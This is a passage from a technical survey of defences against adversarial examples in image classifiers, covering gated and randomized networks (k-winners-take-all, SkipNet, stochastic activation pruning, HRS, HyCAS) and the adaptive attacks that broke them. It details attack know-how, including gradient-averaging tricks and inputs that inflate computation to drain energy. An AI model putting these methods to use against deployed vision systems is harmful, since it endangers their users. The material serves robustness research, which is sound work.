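Robustness rose by 5 to 13 points, and clean accuracy fell by 3 to 5. Xiao and colleagues also checked for a common sign of masked gradients, a black-box attack that does more damage than the white-box ones. They built adversarial images on other networks, including an independently trained copy of the target, and these did less damage than white-box attacks.

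### How attackers got past it

That check used only transfer attacks, which are often weak. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on one of the adversarially trained k-winners networks and measured a robust accuracy of 18.50%, compared with the reported 52.4%. The two PGD variants reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB, which also uses gradients, didn't fool the network on any image. Square Attack, which uses queries instead of gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, lower than any of the gradient attacks did. This was the sign Xiao and colleagues had looked for.

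In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests. For k-winners-take-all, they first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction from a clean image, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The scores stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, so each gradient was correct for its own plateau but gave the attacker no information about the next one.

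They therefore estimated the average slope over the neighbourhood of the image. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation equal to the limit of 8/255, and moved in the direction that was best on average. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Averaging works because it turns a jump into a slope. In the one-pixel example, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average score is 1.14 around $x = 0.55$ and 0.86 around $x = 0.45$, so it falls towards the side where the gate closes. The attacker has to average the scores, because averaging the gradients would give −1 again. Tramèr and colleagues describe estimating slopes from differences in the model's output, which fits this account, but their printed formula averages gradients.

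The defence probably doesn't force attackers to do much computation. Although the attack needs about two million random samples per image, Square Attack achieved most of the same effect with 5,000 queries, which is not many for someone who has the network on their own computer.

The defence also undid the benefit of adversarial training. A ReLU network trained on PGD images keeps roughly 44% accuracy under strong attacks, but the k-winners network kept almost none. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same effect in other defences. If the training attack can't reliably find adversarial images, the network trains on images that are too easy and learns little from them. Tramèr and colleagues also note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

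Other researchers kept the winner-takes-all idea and added randomness. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that networks in which small groups of units compete stayed robust under AutoAttack and under attacks that average over the random draws. The networks were also adversarially trained, and the attacks were standard ones, so this is weaker evidence than robustness to an attack designed for the competition between units.

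### Lagged and leaded gradients

A gate with a threshold is simpler than k-winners-take-all, because each unit has one score and the attacker can see how far that score is from the threshold. An ordinary gradient doesn't include this distance. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021) called this a lagged gradient in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, because it describes the network before the attacker's step, with the gates in their old positions. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022; journal version 2024) extended the work to image classifiers.

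Let $\Phi(x)$ be the output of a unit when it runs, and $g(x)$ its gate, so that the unit contributes $g(x)\,\Phi(x)$. The ordinary gradient treats the gate as a constant $\bar g$, equal to 0 or 1:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[g\,\Phi\big]_{\text{lagged}} = \bar g\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

If the gate is closed, this is zero, so the attacker learns nothing about what the unit would do if it ran. The corrected version, which Tao and colleagues call the leaded gradient, adds the gate's own derivative:

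$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[g\,\Phi\big]_{\text{leaded}} = \bar g\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \hat g}{\partial x}\,\Phi, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda q}}$$

Here $q$ is the gating score minus the threshold, $\hat g$ is a smooth substitute for the gate, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how steep $\hat g$ is.

In the one-pixel example, $q = x - 0.5$ and $\Phi = 1$. With $\lambda = 20$, the stand-in has a slope of 3.93 at both $x = 0.45$ and $x = 0.55$. The corrected slope at both points is therefore $-1 + 3.93 = 2.93$, so the attacker now darkens the pixel.

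| Start | Score before | Score after an ordinary step of 0.1 | Score after a corrected step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.45$, gate closed | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| $x = 0.55$, gate open | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.55 |

From $x = 0.55$, the corrected step closes the gate and removes the channel that supported the right answer. From $x = 0.45$, it leaves the attacker slightly worse off, but much less so than the ordinary step does.

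Tao and colleagues compared the two gradients on SkipNet, a ResNet that uses hard gates to skip whole layers. A skipped layer passes its input along unchanged. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after a single FGSM step. Before the attack, accuracy was 77.02% for SkipNet and 77.31% for an ordinary ResNet-101.

| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | SkipNet, ordinary gradient | SkipNet, corrected gradient | ResNet-101 without gates |
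|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.14% | 10.09% | 9.29% |
| 2 | 9.45% | 6.82% | 8.39% |
| 4 | 11.61% | 5.35% | 10.14% |
| 8 | 15.33% | 5.25% | 12.89% |
| 16 | 12.28% | 4.28% | 9.67% |

At the usual limit of 8, the two attacks differ by ten points. SkipNet looks slightly more robust than the network without gates under the ordinary gradient, but much less robust under the corrected one. The corrected attack changed only slightly more gates than the ordinary one (8.10% against 7.86%), so its advantage seems to come from which gates it changes.

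Some of the gain may come from something other than the gate's derivative. Tao and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each attack, from 0.0001 to 40, and small values worked best for large single steps. At 0.0001, the stand-in stays near 0.5 for any moderate score, and its derivative is almost zero. They also used the stand-in in the forward pass, so the attack computes its gradient through a network that multiplies every channel in the gated layers by about 0.5. This could help a one-step attack.

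The gap nearly disappears when the attack has many steps. On CIFAR-10, a 100-step attack on all pixels fooled SkipNet on every image with either gradient. When the attacker could change only 5% of the pixels, AutoAttack succeeded on 54.02% of images with the ordinary gradient and 54.62% with the corrected one. SkipNet had so little robustness that these tests can't show how much the lag would matter in an adversarially trained network.

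The lag matters more in 3D scans. A sparse convolution network divides a scan into small cubes and computes only at cubes that contain points, so moving a point can switch computation on or off. On indoor scans from the ScanNet dataset, Tao and colleagues moved points by up to 1 cm over 50 steps. The network's labelling score, which measures overlap with the true labels, fell from 72.22% to 55.51% with the ordinary gradient and to 10.87% with the corrected one. On street scans from SemanticKITTI, the two gradients gave almost the same score, 29.77% and 29.13%. Tao and colleagues explain that the street network also takes the points' coordinates as input features, so an ordinary gradient can reach them. The indoor network receives only colours as features, so the points' positions affect it mainly by determining which cubes are filled.

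These experiments cover layer skipping and sparse convolution in two and three dimensions, but not channel gates. The formula applies to any unit with a gate, and Tao and colleagues mention channels as one example, so an ordinary gradient probably also lags in a channel-gated network. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Every pixel in such a network still affects the output through the channels that run, so it is more like the street scans than the indoor ones. But CAS collapsed when attackers targeted its auxiliary classifier, which suggests that the lag can still be large if a single decision sets all the gates in a layer.

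### Attacks on computing cost

An attacker can target the computation that hard gates save, as well as the network's accuracy. A small change to an image can push many gating scores past the threshold at once, so that the network computes channels it would otherwise skip. The network may still give the right answer, but it takes longer and uses more energy. Pan and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack, and mention self-driving cars, which need a quick response, and battery-powered devices, which an attacker could drain.

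On ImageNet, the attack restored 99.3% of the computation that ManiDP saves by skipping different channels for different images. If gating had halved the network's arithmetic, the attack would bring it back to about 99.7% of the full amount. The average squared change per pixel value was 0.11 on the 0-to-255 scale, so a typical change was about a third of one intensity level. Saving the image in an ordinary format, which rounds to whole levels, would probably erase much of the change.

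Gated networks differ in how well they resist this attack. In a version of SkipNet that learned its gates partly by reinforcement learning, the attack restored 73.4% of the saved computation on ImageNet but only 30.0% on CIFAR-10. Defenses lowered the ImageNet figure, but it was still 39.2% with adversarial training, 43.8% with JPEG compression and 49.0% with image smoothing.

An operator who checks only accuracy could miss the attack. Pan and colleagues' attack on the standard SkipNet initially cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 36.2%, a drop the operator would notice. When they added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded correct classification, accuracy returned to 77.5% and the attack still restored 99.3% of the computation. The attacker may not need access to the target network, since images built on SkipNet restored 93.7% of the computation that ManiDP had saved.

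Attacks on accuracy seldom increase computation this much by accident. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, studied early-exit networks, which stop at an intermediate classifier once it is confident enough. They generated adversarial images with FGSM on the corresponding networks without exits. On CIFAR-10, 25% to 37% of these images made the early-exit versions of MobileNet and VGG-16 run more than one exit further, which they considered a minor loss of efficiency. They also found that adversarial images transferred less well from fixed networks to early-exit ones than in the other direction. Attackers are therefore at some disadvantage until they learn that the target has exits.

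If a layer always runs the same number of channels and the image only decides which ones, as in feature boosting and suppression, an attacker can change the selection but can't make the network do more computation. But the network also can't do less computation on easy images, which is much of the reason for using threshold gates.

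## Randomly dropping units or switching blocks during inference

When the input image alone determines a network's gates, an attacker can work them out, because the same image always produces the same gates. A defender can instead choose at random which parts of the network run, and choose again for each inference. Researchers have tried this with single activations, whole blocks of layers, filters and channel masks. The defense depends mostly on how much the randomly chosen networks have in common, since an image that exploits a shared weakness will fool most of them.

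### How stochastic activation pruning works

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) introduced SAP, a method that defenders can add to a trained network without retraining it. The idea comes from game theory, where a player whose strategy the opponent knows often does best by acting at random.

SAP treats each layer separately, after ReLU. It divides the size of each activation $h_j$ by the layer's total to get $p_j$. It then makes $r$ draws from the layer with those odds, returning each activation to the pool after it comes up. SAP keeps every activation that came up at least once, sets the others to zero, and divides each survivor by its chance of surviving, $q_j$:

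$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r, \qquad \tilde{h}_j = \begin{cases} h_j/q_j, & \text{if drawn at least once} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer has four activations, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and $r = 4$. The total is 5.

| Activation | Odds on each draw | Chance of surviving four draws | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.974 | 3.08 |
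| 1 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 1.45 |

If the draws pick the 3 three times and the 1 once, the layer outputs 3.08, 1.69, 0 and 0. The next run may give a different output. The division compensates for runs that drop an activation. For example, the activation of 1 becomes 1.69 on 59% of runs and 0 on the rest, so it averages 1. Later layers aren't linear, so the network's average output still shifts a little, but Dhillon and colleagues found that the network worked without retraining.

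The number of draws determines how strong the defence is. With very many draws, almost all activations survive and the network behaves as it would without the defence. Dhillon and colleagues mostly used as many draws as the layer has activations, so at most about 63% of the activations in a large layer survive.

Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) randomly drops individual activations rather than whole channels. A channel with large activations loses few of its positions and one with small activations loses most, so the effect somewhat resembles a noisy gate on each channel.

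Weak activations change the most. When $p_j$ is small, $q_j$ is close to $r p_j$, so an activation that survives is scaled to about the layer's total divided by $r$, however small it was. With as many draws as activations, that is the layer's average. A feature barely present in the image therefore occasionally appears at average strength. To counter this noise, Dhillon and colleagues averaged the network's output over many passes. This averaging is part of the method, so each classification takes many times more computation.

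### The evidence for SAP

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a ResNet-20 that classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Most of their attacks were FGSM, with the gradient averaged over 100 random draws. They also added SAP to a network adversarially trained on 80% clean images and 20% images perturbed by 2 intensity levels. SAP made no difference to this network at small perturbations, but it raised accuracy by 7.8 points at 16 levels and 7.9 points at 32. These perturbations are two and four times the usual limit, and FGSM takes only one step.

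They ran one iterative attack, with steps of one intensity level and 10 draws per step. They computed it once through SAP and once through the original network, without the defence.

| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Original network | SAP, attacked through SAP | SAP, attacked through the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
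| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At 4 levels, the attacker who ignored SAP did far more damage than the one who accounted for it, which is a sign of masked gradients. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise and heavy computation of iterative attacks on SAP.

One backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so averaging over 1,000 draws took about six hours. Using more draws lowered SAP's accuracy further, but with 1,000 draws SAP still beat the original network at changes of 1 and 2 levels.

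SAP also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, from 89.8% to 83.3% in the table above. When Dhillon and colleagues added SAP to agents that play Atari games, their scores without an attack fell in all six games, by 4.5% to 65.8%. Under small perturbations, SAP raised scores in almost every test, in one game by a factor of about 35, though a relative gain that large mostly means that the unprotected agent had scored close to zero.

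### A broken defence, a faulty attack and a better one

In their study of masked gradients, Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with PGD, averaging the gradient over 10 draws at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by dividing by survival probabilities close to zero. SAP's accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all ten runs, so SAP seemed ineffective as a defense.

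SAP's lead author and the attacker who had re-implemented it later published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). It explains that Carlini's version of SAP left out the averaging over many passes, which lowered clean accuracy below SAP's published 83%. To recover the accuracy, Carlini had set $r$ to twice the number of activations. In the example above, that would mean eight draws instead of four, and the chances of surviving would rise from 0.974, 0.590 and 0.344 to 0.999, 0.832 and 0.570. The network that the 2018 attack broke was therefore much less random than the one Dhillon and colleagues had proposed.

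Dhillon and Carlini restored the original value of $r$ and averaged the output over 100 passes. The 2018 attack then reached its target class on fewer than half the images, even with more than 10,000 steps. This attack was targeted, meaning it had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. SAP was as accurate as its designers had reported.

They then looked for signs of masked gradients and tested SAP on adversarial images built on the undefended network. These images made SAP predict the attacker's target class 70% of the time. This result led them to a form of BPDA that runs the real SAP network in the forward pass but omits the random dropping from the backward pass, so the gradients are those of the undefended network.

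| Version of SAP | Where the gradients come from | Result at a limit of 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled draws, no averaging of outputs | SAP, averaged over 10 draws | 0% accuracy |
| Correct | SAP, same attack | Under 50% targeted success |
| Correct | Undefended network, SAP ignored | 70% targeted success |
| Correct | Undefended network, with SAP run forwards | 0.1% accuracy |

SAP's formula suggests why the undefended network's gradients worked so well. SAP preserves each activation's average, so a small rise in an activation raises its average output by the same amount, a slope of 1. An attacker who leaves out the dropping gets that slope, but one who differentiates through SAP may not. In the four-activation example, differentiating a survivor's value, including the divisor, gives an average slope of 0.94 for the activation of 3 but only 0.24 for each activation of 0.5. The rest of the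 slope comes from an activation surviving more often as it rises, and averaging gradients from individual draws misses this, however many draws the attacker uses. Hard gates mislead attackers in the same way when the gradient treats the gate as fixed. An attacker who treats SAP's divisor as a constant gets the right average slope for the layer, but each draw's gradient is still very noisy.

So a network can be hard to attack with gradients without being robust. The correct version of SAP withstood 10,000 steps of expectation over transformation, the standard method for attacking randomized defences. But when the attacker changed the source of the gradients, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, about as low as an undefended network's. Athalye and colleagues were right that SAP is not robust, although their experiment was faulty. Correcting that experiment without also changing the gradient source would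 have wrongly suggested that SAP was robust.

Dhillon and Carlini add that BPDA often weakens an attack because its gradients are deliberately incorrect, so defenders can't run it once and rely on the result. They say the error was discovered because both teams had released their code, and that Carlini should have noticed it earlier, since a re-implementation that needs a different setting from the original is probably not the same method.

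### Plain dropout and added noise

Dropout is an older technique that switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Defensive dropout, proposed in 2018, also drops units at inference, possibly at a different rate. Unlike SAP, it is equally likely to drop strong and weak activations.

Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout gave almost no protection, whether they added it to a trained network or trained the network with it. They suspect that training with dropout teaches all the randomly thinned networks to compute much the same function. If so, a change to the input that fools one of them will fool the others.

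They also added random noise to a trained network's weights or activations, or multiplied them by random factors, and none of these made it more robust. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, had more success when they trained the network with the noise. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the weights preserved a network's accuracy but did not make it more robust. Noise of 0.02, applied only at inference, reduced its accuracy to chance. Training with the noise restored its accuracy, and at 0.07 the network became more robust but less accurate on clean images.

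The best design in their comparison was RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first and 0.1 before the others. Adding noise only in the first layer or only in the later layers worked less well. When Dziedzic and Krishnan averaged PGD's gradients over 10 draws of the noise, RobustNet's accuracy fell by about 10% more than under ordinary PGD, and further draws reduced it by less and less.

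Dziedzic and Krishnan interpret that levelling-off as evidence that RobustNet hides its gradients by randomising them and that averaging only partly recovers them. If so, stronger attacks could lower RobustNet's accuracy further. The SAP erratum supports their caution, since the averaged attack on SAP also levelled off well short of what was possible. A more informative test would keep RobustNet's noise on in the forward pass but compute gradients with it switched off.

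An attacker doesn't need to know what kind of noise a defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan used a single adaptive step to build adversarial images against a network that adds Laplace noise to its input, then tested them on six networks that each distort the input differently. These networks classified 91% to 93% of clean images correctly.

| How the network distorts the input | Accuracy on images built against Laplace noise |
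|---|---|
| Frequency-based compression | 3.1% |
| Fewer colour levels | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.8% |
| Compression by singular value decomposition | 24.6% |
| Uniform noise | 39.2% |
| Laplace noise | 46.7% |

The images transferred well because the six distortions have much the same effect. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the size of a distortion mattered far more than its type. With no limit on the number of steps, the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

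### Switching between copies of a block

Noise and dropout vary a single network, and the attacker can use that network as a guide to all its variants. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*. Their method, HRS, divides a network into blocks of consecutive layers and stores several copies of each block, with the same structure but different weights. On every run, a random switch in each block picks one copy to process the input.

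Wang and colleagues call these copies "channels", so a reader who comes to HRS from work on channel gating may misread it. An HRS "channel" is a parallel copy of several layers, each containing many ordinary channels in the sense of feature maps. HRS changes no channel strengths. It replaces all the feature maps in a block at once. (Dziedzic and Krishnan use the word in a third sense, borrowed from communications engineering, for anything that distorts a signal on its way to the network.)

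A network with two blocks and 30 copies of each contains 900 possible paths, which Wang and colleagues train in 60 runs. They train 30 complete networks from different random starts, then keep the first block of each and freeze it. Next they train 30 second blocks, switching the first block at random so that each second block learns to work with all the frozen ones. Inference takes about as much compute as in an ordinary network, since only one path runs, but the defender has to store 30 times as many weights.

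Wang and colleagues tested HRS on a small CIFAR-10 network with 79.17% clean accuracy. They measured how much the gradient varies from draw to draw, and how often PGD failed, averaged over several attack strengths.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Standard deviation of the gradient | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.17% | 0 | 29.18% |
| SAP | 79.16% | 0.03 | 29.40% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.02% | 0.52 | 32.62% |
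| Gaussian noise | 78.04% | 0.64 | 39.92% |
| HRS, 10 copies per block | 78.93% | 0.74 | 61.03% |
| HRS, 30 copies per block | 78.69% | 0.80 | 69.70% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD attacks succeeded 51.1% of the time against 30-copy HRS and 100% against all the other random defences. Adversarial training that stopped as many attacks reduced clean accuracy by about seven points more than HRS did.

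The comparison favours HRS because Wang and colleagues used weak versions of the other defences to keep clean accuracy similar. They applied SAP only between the first two fully connected layers, whereas Dhillon and colleagues applied it throughout the network. They used Gaussian noise at a tenth of the recommended strength because the full strength cut accuracy to 60%. So the table shows that HRS protects better than the other defences when the loss of accuracy is small, but not how strong those defences can be.

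The attacks were also targeted, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the network didn't predict the target class, even if it still misclassified the image. Robust accuracy at 8/255 could therefore be considerably lower than the 48.9% attack failure rate.

They tested HRS against two adaptive attacks. The first averaged the gradient over 10 draws, which helped only slightly. The second picked a single path and attacked it as a fixed network, and its result is the best evidence for the design. This approach works against dropout and noise, because turning off the randomness leaves the network that all the variants derive from. Against HRS it did worse than an ordinary attack, because no path is more central than any other.

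But the centre of HRS is the average of all its paths, and ten draws cover at most 10 of the 900 paths at each step. An attacker with the weights could compute the average exactly by running all 30 first blocks and passing each result through all 30 second blocks. In this network the second block is two small fully connected layers, so the exact average would take little more computation than 30 ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues report no attack of this kind. They stopped at 10 draws because more had brought no significant gain in a pilot test, but the attack on SAP also stopped improving.

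The PGD settings make the tests weaker still. The step size was 0.1 and the limit 8/255, or about 0.03. If both refer to pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, every step overshoots the limit and the projection moves each pixel value back to the edge of the allowed range, so the image depends only on the direction of the latest gradient. A smaller step would let the attack accumulate gradient information from hundreds of draws, which matters more when the network is random than when it is fixed.

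Adding blocks improved robustness when the number of stored weights stayed the same. With five copies per block, PGD with the C&W loss succeeded 85.5% of the time against one block, 81.2% against two and 65.9% against three. Clean accuracy was 78.78%, 78.74% and 74.92%, so most of the gain in robustness came with a drop in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested HRS against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker learns an input transformation that makes a classifier perform a different task. Their attack made an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier recognise handwritten digits with 95.07% accuracy, and HRS reduced this much more than the other defences did. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) objects that this test assumed the attacker had the model's weights, which is unrealistic for reprogramming. No independent team appears to have published an attack designed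 for HRS, so its reported results still depend on its designers' own tests.

### Random filters and masks

Recent defences randomise the filters that produce channels, or the gates that scale them. Dong and Xu introduced random projection filters in 2023, which are convolutional filters with random weights instead of learned ones. Each filter outputs a random mixture of the input channels. These mixtures roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so later layers can still tell images apart. Redrawing the filter gives the attacker a different channel.

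*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a network for medical images that replaces only some of its filters with random ones, because too many random filters add noise and hinder optimisation.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a defence that combines random filters with random masks. HyCAS replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel streams, one of which uses random projection filters. It also computes a gate for each channel and each position, much as squeeze-and-excitation does, then adds noise to the gates and clips them to between 0 and 1. The network learns during training how much noise each channel gets.

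On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 57.5% for a baseline trained on noisy inputs to 70.1% for the full HyCAS system. The random masks, which Dhar and colleagues added last, accounted for 3.4 points of that gain. On chest X-rays, HyCAS scored 89.5% on clean images and 86.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 89.1% and 74.2% for an adversarially trained network. The defence takes about 15 times as much computation as the network it replaces, and inference with ResNet-50 went from 4.6 to 68.3 milliseconds per image.

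The loss under AutoAttack was only 2.6 points, but the attack was weak. Dhar and colleagues held the random filters and masks fixed while they built each adversarial image, then drew a fresh set to classify it, so the attacker used a single draw instead of averaging over many. They note in the same paper that attackers have often beaten random defences by averaging over the noise.

Attacking one random draw and testing on another is in effect a transfer attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures the effect of this on defences that clean up images with a random diffusion process. Adversarial changes built under different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and building images under one draw and testing them under another reproduced the robustness that earlier work had reported. The published scores for those defences therefore largely measured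 how poorly attacks transfer between draws. HyCAS's scores may measure the same thing.

There are two other reasons for caution about HyCAS's results. Dhar and colleagues report results on four medical datasets under PGD and under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack. HyCAS's accuracy and its spread over repeated runs are identical to the last digit under both attacks, while almost all the other methods' results differ. One set of figures was probably carried over from the other. The paper also gives a PGD step size of 20/255, which is larger than either perturbation limit it tests, so those attacks would overshoot at every step, as the attacks on HRS seem to have done.

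One of HyCAS's mathematical guarantees bounds how fast the network's output can change, assuming that the random masks don't depend on the image. But the masks start from gates that HyCAS computes from the layer's own features, so changing the image changes the gates, and the proof doesn't cover this. A separate guarantee, based on adding noise to the input and counting votes, doesn't assume that the masks are independent of the image.

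*DRIFT* trains input filters to have diverging gradients and uses four of them at random. It argues that averaging over draws defeats most random defences because the gradients from different draws point in similar directions, which it calls gradient consensus. It measures this consensus by the squared cosine of the angle between two filters' gradients. The argument fits what happened to SAP, whose variants all resemble the original network.

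The theory behind the training is weaker than it looks. It bounds how well an attack built on one filter works on another, and in this bound the effect shrinks with the squared cosine. But the bound is derived from a first-order approximation in which the effect shrinks with the cosine itself. If the cosine is 0.1, the approximation gives a tenth of the effect, while the bound gives a hundredth. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who optimises against all four filters together, and with only four, that attacker can average over them exactly instead of sampling. When the designers tested attacks that averaged over 5, 10 and 20 draws, accuracy fell as the number of draws rose.

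| Defence | What changes at random | Draws the attacker averaged at each step |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, tests by Dhillon and colleagues | Single activations | 100 in one-step attacks, 10 in the iterative attack |
| SAP, tests by Athalye and colleagues | Single activations | 10 |
| RobustNet | Noise before every convolutional layer | 10, with little gain from more |
| HRS | Copies of blocks | 10 |
| *DRIFT* | Filters in front of the classifier | 5, 10 and 20 |
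| HyCAS | Filters and channel masks | 1, held fixed during the attack |

A defender can also make the random draws once, before testing, and classify every image by a majority vote over them, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes. The resulting classifier is deterministic, so attackers don't have to estimate anything. A theorem in the paper bounds the loss of robustness. If attackers can make the random classifier wrong 20% of the time on average, they can fool a large enough fixed vote on at most about 50% of images.

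That guarantee is loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at a limit of 8/255, it requires roughly 87 million draws, far too many for practical use. But in the paper's experiments, which used far fewer draws, a network did better when it trained on the same fixed draws that it would use at inference. A fixed vote is also a useful check on any of the defences in the table, because an attack on it can compute exact gradients through every draw. If the defence's accuracy collapses once the draws are fixed, its robustness had depended on the attacker not knowing them.

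## When a random choice of network can help

A defender who drops units at random or switches between stored blocks is in effect choosing a network at random from many. The attacker knows the probability of each network but not which one was chosen. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy, and in simple cases its benefit can be calculated exactly.

### Two networks drawn at equal odds

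Suppose a defender has networks A and B and tosses a coin to decide which one classifies an image. An attacker can fool A with one small change and B with another, but no single change within the size limit fools both. Either network alone has 0% robust accuracy on this image, because the attacker can use the change that fools it. With the coin toss, the attacker's best change fails half the time, so robust accuracy is 50%. If one change could fool both networks, robust accuracy would stay at 0%.

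Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turned this into an exact formula. For each image, they take the share of networks that the attacker can fool one at a time and subtract the largest share that a single change fools. They call the difference the matching penny gap, $\pi$, after a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. If $R$ is the average error under the best possible attack, then

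$$R(\text{random choice}) = \text{average of } R \text{ over the networks} \;-\; \text{average of } \pi \text{ over the images}$$

The formula holds for any number of networks and classes. It assumes that the attacker always finds the best change and gets only one try per image, so it doesn't cover attackers who can keep trying.

The table applies it to 100 images and two networks drawn at equal odds.

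| What the attacker can do | Images | Correct, A alone | Correct, B alone | Correct on average, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool neither network | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fool only A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Fool only B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fool either, but not with the same change | 25 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Fool both with one change | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | | 40% | 50% | 57.5% |

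The networks average 45%, and the 25 images in the fourth row add 12.5 points. If a single change to each of those images had fooled both networks, the coin toss would have scored 45%, and always using B would have been better. The gain from such images therefore has to outweigh the loss from sometimes using a weaker network. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that a random choice beats the best single network exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the networks' average error and the best one's.

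Choosing a network at random can prevent anywhere from none to all of the errors an attacker could cause. In one infinite family of linear classifiers, the attacker can fool any one classifier but never two with the same change, so a random choice is always right under attack even though each classifier alone is always wrong. In another family, the decision boundaries are parallel, so an attacker who crosses the furthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones, and choosing at random gives no gain.

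### Masks over one set of weights

Random channel masks produce many networks from one set of weights, and those networks probably share most of their weaknesses. For a linear classifier, this is certain. Suppose the score is $\sum_j m_j w_j x_j$, with fixed weights $w_j$ and a random mask that sets each gate $m_j$ to zero or a positive number. An attacker who can shift every input by $\epsilon$ lowers the score most by shifting each one against the sign of its weight. This attack is the best one for every mask, so the gap is zero however many masks there are.

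Masks in a deep network sit between layers, where two channels can respond to the same pixel in opposite ways. The attacker's best change to the input can therefore differ from mask to mask, and the gap can be positive. The gap is probably small in most cases, though nobody appears to have measured it for channel masks. A small gap would fit the result for stochastic activation pruning, which lost nearly all its accuracy once the attacker took gradients from the undefended network.

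Separate weights don't guarantee a gap either. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, chose at random among three ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ordinary images. Standard PGD, with no averaging over draws, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. They concluded that PGD found changes that fooled all three because the networks shared an architecture.

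They then adversarially trained three different architectures, one of them a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With training limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the three networks averaged 30%, 47% and 52% under PGD, and a random choice among them scored 29%, 42% and 47% under AutoAttack. A random choice can't be less robust than its members are on average, so its lower scores are probably due to AutoAttack being the stronger attack. The comparison gives no sign of a large gap between the random choice and the average, although with 500 test images it could miss a gap of a few points.

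### What theorems prove for and against randomness

The best-known argument for randomness comes from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), which treats classification with two labels as a game between an attacker and a defender. Against any fixed classifier, the attacker does best to push images near the boundary across it. The defender then does best to relabel the strip near the boundary, which creates a new boundary for the attacker to use. Pinot and colleagues prove that this cycle never ends, so no fixed classifier is the best response to the strongest attack against it.

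For any fixed classifier, consider a second one that does best against the strongest attack on the first. Randomly using the first most of the time and the second occasionally provably gives a strictly lower error under attack than always using the first. In one illustration, an attacker can move eight points across the original boundary. Adversarial training reduces this to seven, and a half-and-half mixture reduces it to 6.5 on average.

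The proof assumes that there are only two labels, that the attacker doesn't randomise, and that the attacker is penalised either for each image changed or for the size of the changes. Without the penalty, the game can settle into a state where the attacker moves every image towards the boundary and the defender has no better reply. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which may be tiny.

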